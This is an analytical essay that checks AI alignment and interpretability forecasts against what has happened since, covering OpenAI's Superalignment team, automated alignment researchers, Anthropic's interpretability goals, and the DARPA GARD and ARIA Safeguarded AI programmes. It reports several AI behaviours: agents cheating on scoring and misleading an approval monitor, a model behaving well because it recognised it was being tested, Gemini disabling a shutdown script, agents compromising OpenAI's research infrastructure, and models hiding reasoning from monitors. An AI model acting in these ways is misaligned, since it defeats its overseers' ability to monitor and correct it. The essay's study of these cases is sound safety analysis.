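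Leike explained the reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2023. He did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and thought that perhaps nobody alive today could. But he thought people might manage to align the next generation of models. If that produced a trustworthy system as capable as the human researchers, that system could align the generation after it, and so on.

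It is hard to know whether to trust the first system. If it writes a paper recommending an alignment method, human reviewers might miss a flaw, including one the system put there on purpose. OpenAI therefore planned to use AI to help people check difficult work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It would then test the whole process on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

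Leike expected systems that were good at machine learning research to appear whether or not OpenAI built them. He said his team was trying to make such systems trustworthy enough to use, not to build them.

Filan asked Leike where the team should be after two years if it was on track. Leike worked backwards from the deadline and said the automated researcher should be mostly finished after three years, in mid-2026, leaving a year to use it. After two years, in mid-2025, he said, the team should have a good sense of which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering.

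### How confident its leaders were

OpenAI said in its announcement that it was optimistic, but gave no probability. Leike told Filan he was 85% confident that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. He did not say by when. When Filan mentioned a play-money market that put the plan's chances at 15%, Leike pointed out that the market was on success within four years, which could be much harder. He also told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work", again without giving a date.

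Scoring the July 2027 date as an 85% forecast would therefore be a mistake, because someone could consistently believe that a plan has an 85% chance of working eventually and a 30% chance of working within four years.

Leike's optimism came largely from progress on existing models. Language models already understood a great deal about what people value, and training them on human ratings had worked much better than he expected. He accepted that this training would not be enough for superintelligence, but argued that success in aligning the models of 2023 should count for something, since failure would have made everyone more pessimistic. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a model can know what people want without caring about it. Leike agreed that getting models to care was the main unsolved question, so much of his evidence was about the easier part of the problem.

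### The computing power and the end of the team

The 20% pledge applied to the chips OpenAI had or had on order in July 2023. Leike thought this was plausibly more than everyone else's investment in alignment combined.

According to Kahn's sources, the team got a share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

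On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking its promise. Leike had also told 80,000 Hours that the computing power was for solving the problem and not necessarily for his team. OpenAI has far more computing power now than in 2023, so it may since have used more than the promised amount on alignment. But it did not answer Kahn's questions, and it is hard for outsiders to check a pledge that can be read in so many ways.

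In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, voted as a board member to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon got his job back, and Sutskever never returned to work. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, though another said the shortage had existed from the start.

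Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing the models it was developing over theoretical ways to make future ones safe. In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work again, merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

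### An abandoned plan and an open forecast

OpenAI's plan failed in May 2024, but the date it set for solving the problem has not passed. By 5 December 2026, 41 of the 48 months had gone by, so the slip ratio will be at least 0.85, which is not evidence that the forecast was optimistic. If another company solved the problem in the spring of 2027, the forecast would be right even though OpenAI abandoned its plan.

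If nobody solves the problem by then, the missed forecast will be hard to interpret. OpenAI was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort" would work, but the team meant to lead that effort did not exist for most of the four years. Sutskever and Leike may have judged the research correctly but misjudged their employer. A study of how well researchers judge difficult problems should probably leave this case out.

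A government that had relied on the four-year deadline would have less reason to excuse the forecast, because budget disputes and resignations are ordinary causes of delay.

Leike had allowed for a different cause of delay, that AI models might be too weak to do useful alignment research. OpenAI tried using GPT-4 for this in 2023 and found it wasn't smart enough. By 2026, model capability was no longer the main obstacle.

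### Where the problem stood in September 2026

Ten months before the deadline, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling up at maximum speed "for much longer". This is a lower standard than the one OpenAI set in 2023, since a company might be able to train its next few models safely without knowing how to align a superintelligence. If no lab meets it, none meets the 2023 standard either.

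Pachocki explains why the two main methods of alignment training fall short. The first rewards a model for following a written set of principles, which works well in most situations but can fail in unfamiliar ones. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents took actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere, though they did not try to manipulate people. The second method builds on the examples of good behaviour in a model's early training data. But later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit whatever achieves the goal.

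Because neither method is reliable, developers need to check the results. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

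Pachocki also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and he hopes researchers can make the chain of thought easier to monitor again. But he thinks a satisfactory theory of how models behave in new situations is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI.

This makes it doubtful that anyone reached Leike's first interim milestone, knowing by mid-2025 which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy. If nobody had reached it by the time of Pachocki's essay, its slip ratio is already above 1.5. However, Leike was describing what it would take to be on course, not predicting that the team would get there. The milestone is also vague enough that OpenAI could argue it has a good sense of the techniques and is now improving them.

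On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened security and monitoring. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety.

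OpenAI said in 2023 that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is one member who remains unconvinced. In an interview recorded in June 2026 and summarised by Reed, he said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but there was no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI advanced from human level to superintelligence. He thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

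### How much of the route exists

Leike's second interim milestone was to have the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI's team did not build one, but in August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, published a test of something similar. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they gave AI agents the job of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty.

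Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

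The agents improved the target model on all ten problems. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also raised scores on tests the agents had not been told about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the check for side effects was fairly weak, because it could miss a drop of up to about 11 points in a model's general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

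Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The people had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check for side effects and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with six human researchers' average of 20%, but the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for dividing the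 work, rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine those methods.

A further experiment came closer to OpenAI's idea of using one generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. The same auditing tool guided the work and produced the scores, so the scores may overstate the improvement. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training.

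All of this work aimed to improve a score. Chen and colleagues chose problems on which public tests or automated audits can measure progress, partly because an agent is less dangerous when an objective test, rather than a fallible person, decides whether its method works. OpenAI's plan, by contrast, was for work that is too difficult for people to judge, so that they have to rely on the system that produced it.

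The agents could not be trusted in that way. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retested the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the cheating affected the reported results. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid being caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

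In an earlier experiment, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents worked on how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem from OpenAI's own agenda. The Superalignment team had published a paper on it in December 2023. The agents outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

An automated alignment researcher therefore exists for problems whose solutions can be clearly scored, and it arrived roughly when Leike wanted one. The work meant to make it trustworthy on other problems is behind schedule.

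### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI set new goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman was as cautious as the company had been in 2023. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

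OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The slip ratio is about 1, whether the deadline was the beginning or the end of September.

OpenAI made this judgement itself, using its own measurements. When it set the goal, The Decoder reported that Pachocki had spoken more loosely of a system that would significantly accelerate human research. The narrower definition had already appeared in March, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days.

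According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. But between January and July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully required at least one human intervention. The agents could still count as interns, since the definition includes human direction, but they are some way from the researcher planned for 2028. Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI's Plan*, quotes Pachocki describing that system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

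OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, so the 2028 goal revives part of the 2023 plan. But Leike expected AI to gain research ability anyway. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace.

### Horizon, subject or ease of measurement?

| Goal | Set | Due | Months ahead | State in December 2026 |
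|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know how to make an automated researcher trustworthy (Leike's mark) | July 2023 | Mid-2025 | 24 | Probably not reached |
| Automated alignment researcher mostly finished (Leike's mark) | July 2023 | Mid-2026 | 36 | Exists for measurable problems |
| Superintelligence alignment solved | July 2023 | July 2027 | 48 | Open, team disbanded |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | About 10 | Reached, according to OpenAI |
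| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | About 28 | Open |

The intern goal had a shorter deadline than the Superalignment goal, concerned capability instead of safety, and was much easier to measure. A comparison of these two goals alone can't show which difference mattered.

Anthropic's roadmap helps with the second. It included a safety goal, an automated search for jailbreaks, with a horizon of 316 days, almost the same as the intern's, and Anthropic finished it early. The agents in the August study also made quick progress on safety problems. Anthropic did worse on upholding Claude's constitution, a goal with a shorter horizon of 224 days but a much vaguer test. These few cases suggest that how easily progress can be measured matters more than whether the goal concerns safety.

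Alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and Chen and colleagues expect this difference to hold alignment back. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. But some failures may appear only after a model has been working for days, and researchers might need many long runs to see them reliably. Leike had already told Filan that he worried less about systems not being aligned enough than about nobody really knowing how aligned they were.

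Ease of measurement also affects who can declare success. OpenAI could use its own definition to announce that it had an intern, but it had said that it would need to convince the sceptics that it had solved superintelligence alignment. The two outcomes may therefore differ partly because of who judged them.

OpenAI's priorities are another possible explanation. By March 2026 it had made the automated researcher its "North Star", according to Heaven, whereas it had repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips. A company can make its own forecast come true by spending enough on the work, and an AI that speeds up research has commercial value.

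The effect of the horizon is harder to isolate, because Leike's first milestone was only 24 months ahead and probably slipped too. The automated researcher due in March 2028 will be a better test, because it is a capability goal like the intern but almost three times as far ahead. OpenAI may already be changing the goal's definition. In October 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted a fully autonomous researcher, while the September 2026 announcement describes one that works "under human supervision". Supervision may be a sensible precaution, but it could also make the goal easier to meet.

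## Is interpretability on course for the dates its leaders gave?

Interpretability could provide another way to check models as reading their written reasoning becomes less reliable. In April 2025, Amodei said his company's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His own bet was that it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years.

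### The goal and the bet

The goal sets a lower standard than the bet. Detecting a problem means noticing, for instance, that a model tends to deceive people, while a diagnosis should also explain why. The goal also covers only "most" problems and does not mention very advanced AI. Amodei hoped developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI. The scan would very probably find a wide range of faults, including deception, power-seeking and the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

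In practice the two standards might be nearly the same. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, a method that worked on the best models of 2027 would work on very advanced AI, and he would have largely won his bet years early.

The table shows what share of the time had passed by 5 December 2026. That share is also the lowest slip ratio still possible. The goal appears twice because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

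| Statement | Reading | Months ahead | Share of time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: detect most problems | 1 January 2027 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Goal: detect most problems | 31 December 2027 | 32 | 0.60 |
| Bet: an "MRI for AI" | 5 years (April 2030) | 60 | 0.32 |
| Bet: an "MRI for AI" | 10 years (April 2035) | 120 | 0.16 |

### What would count as meeting the goal

Amodei's essay contains no test for the goal, so anyone judging whether it has been met has to supply one. The answer depends heavily on which problems count. Researchers can collect examples of a known fault, such as flattery, and build a detector for it, but they can't do that for a fault nobody has thought of. A method that found nine minor kinds of fault but missed deception would literally detect most problems. It would still fail at the one for which Amodei thought interpretability mattered most, because a model's outward behaviour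 is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive.

"Most" implies a detection rate above half, and "reliably" suggests something higher. Establishing either rate would take a fair number of trials. If investigators found nine of ten hidden flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. To be 95% confident of a rate of at least 90%, they would need to find 29 out of 29.

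False alarms also matter, but how much depends on the use. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, 100 of which involve deception. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will find 90 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A developer who audits a few models a year can tolerate a much higher false alarm rate, because people can follow up every alarm.

The test should use the newest models and produce results before their release. To be fair, it would give investigators a mix of flawed and sound models without telling them which were which, and let only some of them use interpretability tools. If they all had the tools, it would be unclear whether a success came from looking inside the model.

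### Finding flaws planted on purpose

Anthropic had already tried something similar when Amodei wrote. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise showed that the tools could help, but one flawed model isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

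A more recent tool describes a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe a pattern of activity in a short text, and the other learns to recreate the pattern from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated pattern matches the original, so the text has to contain information about the original pattern.

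Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the new tool did better than agents with other methods and could succeed even without the model's training data. That makes the result more convincing, because an investigator with access to the data might find a planted flaw just by searching the data.

The method does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other means. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects, however, that the tool can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description.

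A simpler method also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in altered models with the same neurons in the original versions. The neurons were usually worse general detectors of harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Planted flaws may be a poor guide to natural ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns that models built to contain flaws are so artificial that researchers can end up studying quirks found nowhere else. Researchers studying a natural flaw also have no unaltered version of the model for comparison.

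### Audits of real models

The clearest success on a real model came from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers measured how its internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

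Ordinary testing had missed this, so looking inside the model clearly helped. But 8% is not the true rate, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Several other subtractions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it any more likely to blackmail, one of the bad behaviours in question. So the measured rate depended on which pattern the researchers chose to remove.

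Anthropic has since made such work routine. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October 2026 evidence from interpretability appeared in all the company's recent system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

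Regular use is a much lower standard than reliable detection. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed only for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and warned that studying a new model this way might take longer than the time available before release. None of the thirteen goals in its roadmap repeats Amodei's 2027 target. The roadmap would have been the natural place to repeat the target if Anthropic had expected to meet it within a year, though the company may have thought it too vague to grade.

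### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

Much of Amodei's optimism in 2025 came from a method called the sparse autoencoder. Language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and expresses the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as hedging or hesitation.

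Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

Google DeepMind also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike the training examples. They did worse than linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to labelled examples of a model's activity. The team had expected the opposite, because it thought a detector built from meaningful features would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

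Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tried the method on tasks where it had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, and matched its results with simpler techniques. They also point out that earlier studies reporting success each examined one example in detail, and that some used weak comparisons. The paper first appeared in February 2025, two months before Amodei's essay, so some of the negative results were already available to him.

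A later experiment suggests one reason for the failures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of the paper, three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produce it.

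Technical progress can mislead forecasters. Google DeepMind's team measured its progress by how closely the dictionaries reproduced a model's activity, and later concluded that it had learned little from half a year of improving that score. Amodei supported his case by noting that a year earlier nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its thoughts. Both advances were real, but neither shows how many of a model's problems an auditor can find.

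Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. Anthropic's goal requires both abilities. Success at finding unforeseen problems is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many there are.

### Two changes of plan

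Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a new strategy in early December 2025. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely by breaking them into parts, working out what each part does and checking the explanations. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable version of it in today's models and tries the simplest methods first.

Sometimes those methods involve no interpretability. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and traced the behavior to ambiguity about which of two instructions took priority. Once the team told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

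Anthropic announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026, four weeks before the earlier reading of Amodei's deadline. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused on a long-term plan to fully understand models' mechanisms. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

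Google DeepMind's change was partly an admission that the old plan had been too optimistic. The team said it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own and other people's, and that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach. It also saw new opportunities, because recent models did things worth studying that earlier ones had not, such as recognising when they were being tested.

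Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing down its reasoning, so reading the reasoning it does write down may catch fewer problems. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why.

The team's change of course is modest evidence that its long-term plan was going more slowly than it had hoped. New needs are a good reason to reassign researchers, but fully understanding models would have met those needs too. The team would have had less reason to change course if it had expected to reach that understanding within a year or so.

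Anthropic's new priorities do not withdraw the 2027 goal. Amodei asked for the detection of most problems, which might not require full understanding. The new priorities include monitoring models for misaligned thoughts they don't write down, which is closer to his goal than the old plan was. However, work that produces results 6 to 18 months after the announcement will do so between June 2027 and June 2028. All of that is too late for a deadline of January 2027, and much of it is too late for December 2027.

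Some researchers think the field is giving up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that scientists like Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only work with benefits they could foresee within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. If the first reader is right, the new strategies could make Anthropic's near-term goal more likely and Amodei's longer-term bet less likely, because a diagnosis depends more on understanding.

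### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Nanda does not expect interpretability alone to show reliably whether a very advanced AI is deceptive. Many people hoped it would, because a lying model can control what it says but seems to have much more difficulty disguising its thoughts. Nanda thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers about what a model is thinking to check the results against. They might find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they can't tell whether the model is honest or they missed something. A capable model might also learn to think in ways the tools can't read.

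He proposes using interpretability as one of several layers of protection. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises a more modest standard: picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Taken literally, tools that met this standard would detect a given concept on about 81% of the occasions the model used it. Repeated checks could raise this to at most 90%, because the tools would never pick up the other 10% of concepts, so more checking would not help if deception depended on one of those.

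This argument is a stronger objection to Amodei's bet than to his company's goal. Nanda is thinking of AI far more capable than people and a very low rate of failure, while a method could miss a third of all problems and still detect most of them. He also accepts that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better, which could happen well before 2035.

### Is the goal still within reach?

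Progress is arguably still on course. Detecting problems often requires only partial understanding of a model, and the successful method in the Sonnet 4.5 audit used a single pair of prompts. The tools are also still improving. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a better way to read the concepts a model uses midway through its reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a higher score, and describes probes that detect the cheating as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

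However, each of these successes concerns a particular tool, model or kind of fault, and the goal was to detect most faults reliably. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025), to which Lindsey contributed, said the field had "considerable distance to cover" on most of its aims, which included monitoring models for signs of dangerous thinking. The field has made some progress since then, but models have also become harder to monitor.

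Success by 1 January 2027 now looks very unlikely. Success by the end of that year is possible but would require unusually fast progress, unless Anthropic adopts a lenient test, such as one that counts only familiar problems. The forecast is still open. If nobody has met the goal by the end of 2027, its slip ratio will be at least 1.6 if the deadline is read as 1 January 2027, and at least 1.0 if it is read as the end of that year.

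Amodei gave both dates in one essay, but they will make a poor test of whether optimism grows with the horizon. Suppose researchers reach his goal of reliably detecting most problems in April 2029 and have the true "MRI for AI" he predicted in April 2032. The goal would have taken 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as planned, while the prediction would have come true within its range. The nearer date would look more optimistic, but perhaps only because it was a goal rather than a prediction.

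## Have research programmes and standards bodies kept to their schedules?

A company can drop a safety goal when its priorities change. Governments tend to write their schedules into contracts, calls for proposals and legal requests, which makes it easier to compare plans with results. Some research agendas written outside companies have no schedule and list only the problems to be solved.

### A list of problems without dates

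The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In its technical agenda from December 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described mathematical problems that they thought researchers should solve before anyone built AI more capable than people. These included how a system should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how to design a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting early but set no date for solving any of the problems.

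MIRI made some progress. "Logical Induction" (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, September 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improve them over time, but the method needs far too much computation for practical use. In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research and kept most of it private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. In January 2024 MIRI announced that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly, and that MIRI would concentrate on policy and public communication.

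MIRI's agenda fell short because of technical difficulty, not a lack of money. MIRI had received its largest grant up to that point in 2020. The agenda had no target date, so its slip ratio can't be calculated, and a record limited to dated forecasts leaves out one of the field's best-known disappointments.

### Four years to make models hard to deceive

DARPA, the American military's research agency, gave dates and numbers for its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The programme dealt with attacks that make a model misread its input. For example, a specially designed sticker might make a system mistake a tank for a school bus.

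*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA's call for proposals of 12 February 2019, describes a 48-month programme in three phases. Applicants were to assume a start on 1 December 2019, so the last phase would end in November 2023. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, general defences against whole classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing defences.

It set two numerical targets for the defences. The first is the share of lost accuracy that a defence restores:

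(*M* − *P*)/(*N* − *P*)

Here *N* is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, *P* is its accuracy under attack with no defence, and *M* is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. A perfect defence scores 1. The second target compares the new defence with an existing one, whose accuracy under attack is *B*:

(*M* − *P*)/(*B* − *P*)

| Phase | Planned end | Share of lost accuracy restored | Gain over existing defence, images | Gain over existing defence, sound and video |
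|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2020 | Over 0.3 | Over 1.3 times | Over 1.3 times |
| 2 | May 2022 | Over 0.7 | Over 2 times | Over 10 times |
| 3 | November 2023 | Over 0.95 | Over 3 times | Over 100 times |

If an attack cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, the defence would have to bring it back to 34% in the first phase, 66% in the second and 86% in the third. The last target for sound and video, a hundredfold gain over the existing defence, is odd because a defence can hardly restore more accuracy than the attack removed. The target can therefore be met only if the existing defence restores less than 1% of the lost accuracy.

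DARPA delivered the GARD programme's tools. In December 2021, about halfway through the programme, it released a public collection that included Armory, a platform for testing defences against known attacks (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *GARD* page also lists a toolbox for defending and evaluating models, a dataset for studying physical attacks such as stickers, and training materials from Google Research.

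It is much less clear whether the defences worked as well as planned. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, saying that the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Neither that article nor DARPA's list of results includes scores against the targets, and a state-of-the-art defence could still restore well under 95% of the lost accuracy.

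A year later, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) introduced another programme, on the security of military AI systems. It said researchers had shown that such systems could be tricked or manipulated, though mostly in laboratory conditions. This is weak evidence about GARD's own defences, but it makes it unlikely that GARD fully succeeded. If nobody had met GARD's final targets by then, their slip ratio, counted from the call for proposals, was already about 1.3.

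The programme itself ended roughly on schedule. Intel, which led one of the research teams, announced its selection for the four-year effort in April 2020, and DARPA planned to wind the programme down in the 2024 fiscal year. This is weak evidence of how well DARPA forecasts, because a programme with a fixed length ends on time whatever its results.

Technical difficulty, rather than a funding cut, probably caused any shortfall in the defences. DARPA requested $10 million for the final year and nothing for the next because the work was finishing, so there is no sign that funding was cut early. The 2019 call had already described the field as increasingly pessimistic because new attacks kept getting past new defences. DARPA also excluded research that would mainly bring gradual improvements, so it probably expected its targets to be hard to reach.

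### Britain's plan for guaranteed safety

The British research agency ARIA took on a harder problem in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued in its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that ordinary testing covers only the questions testers think to ask, so a model that passes might still fail on others. He wanted a mathematical guarantee that the chance of harm would stay below a stated limit in every situation the designers considered plausible.

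People and AI systems would first build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and write down what counts as safe. One example in the thesis requires that the system have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A powerful AI would then design a controller and search for a proof that the controller met the requirement. A much simpler program, which people could verify, would check the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Its guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world, so he wanted teams of people to audit the model.

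The programme had three parts: tools for writing the models and checking the proofs, machine learning to produce them, and applications. Dalrymple hoped to show by the end of the programme that such a system could outperform existing operations in at least one field. The thesis gave the order of the funding rounds but not their calendar dates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published on 2 April 2025, gave those dates.

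| Milestone | Due | Months ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning team approves the requirements for the tools | May 2026 | About 14 | ARIA never chose a team |
| Narrow the applications to two to four areas | July 2026 | About 16 | Dropped in favour of cybersecurity |
| Hand over a full specification of the modelling language | September 2026 | About 18 | Still an aim in May 2026 |
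| Finish the tools and pass the code to the machine-learning organisation | August or September 2027 | About 29 | Open, but that organisation does not exist |
| Deliver products or real pilots in the chosen areas | End of 2027 | About 33 | Open, with a new focus |

ARIA repeated the dates in its second *Safeguarded AI* call (2025), which offered £18 million to one organisation for the machine learning. Applications closed on 1 October. On 28 November, when the full schedule was less than eight months old, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency had stopped the selection.

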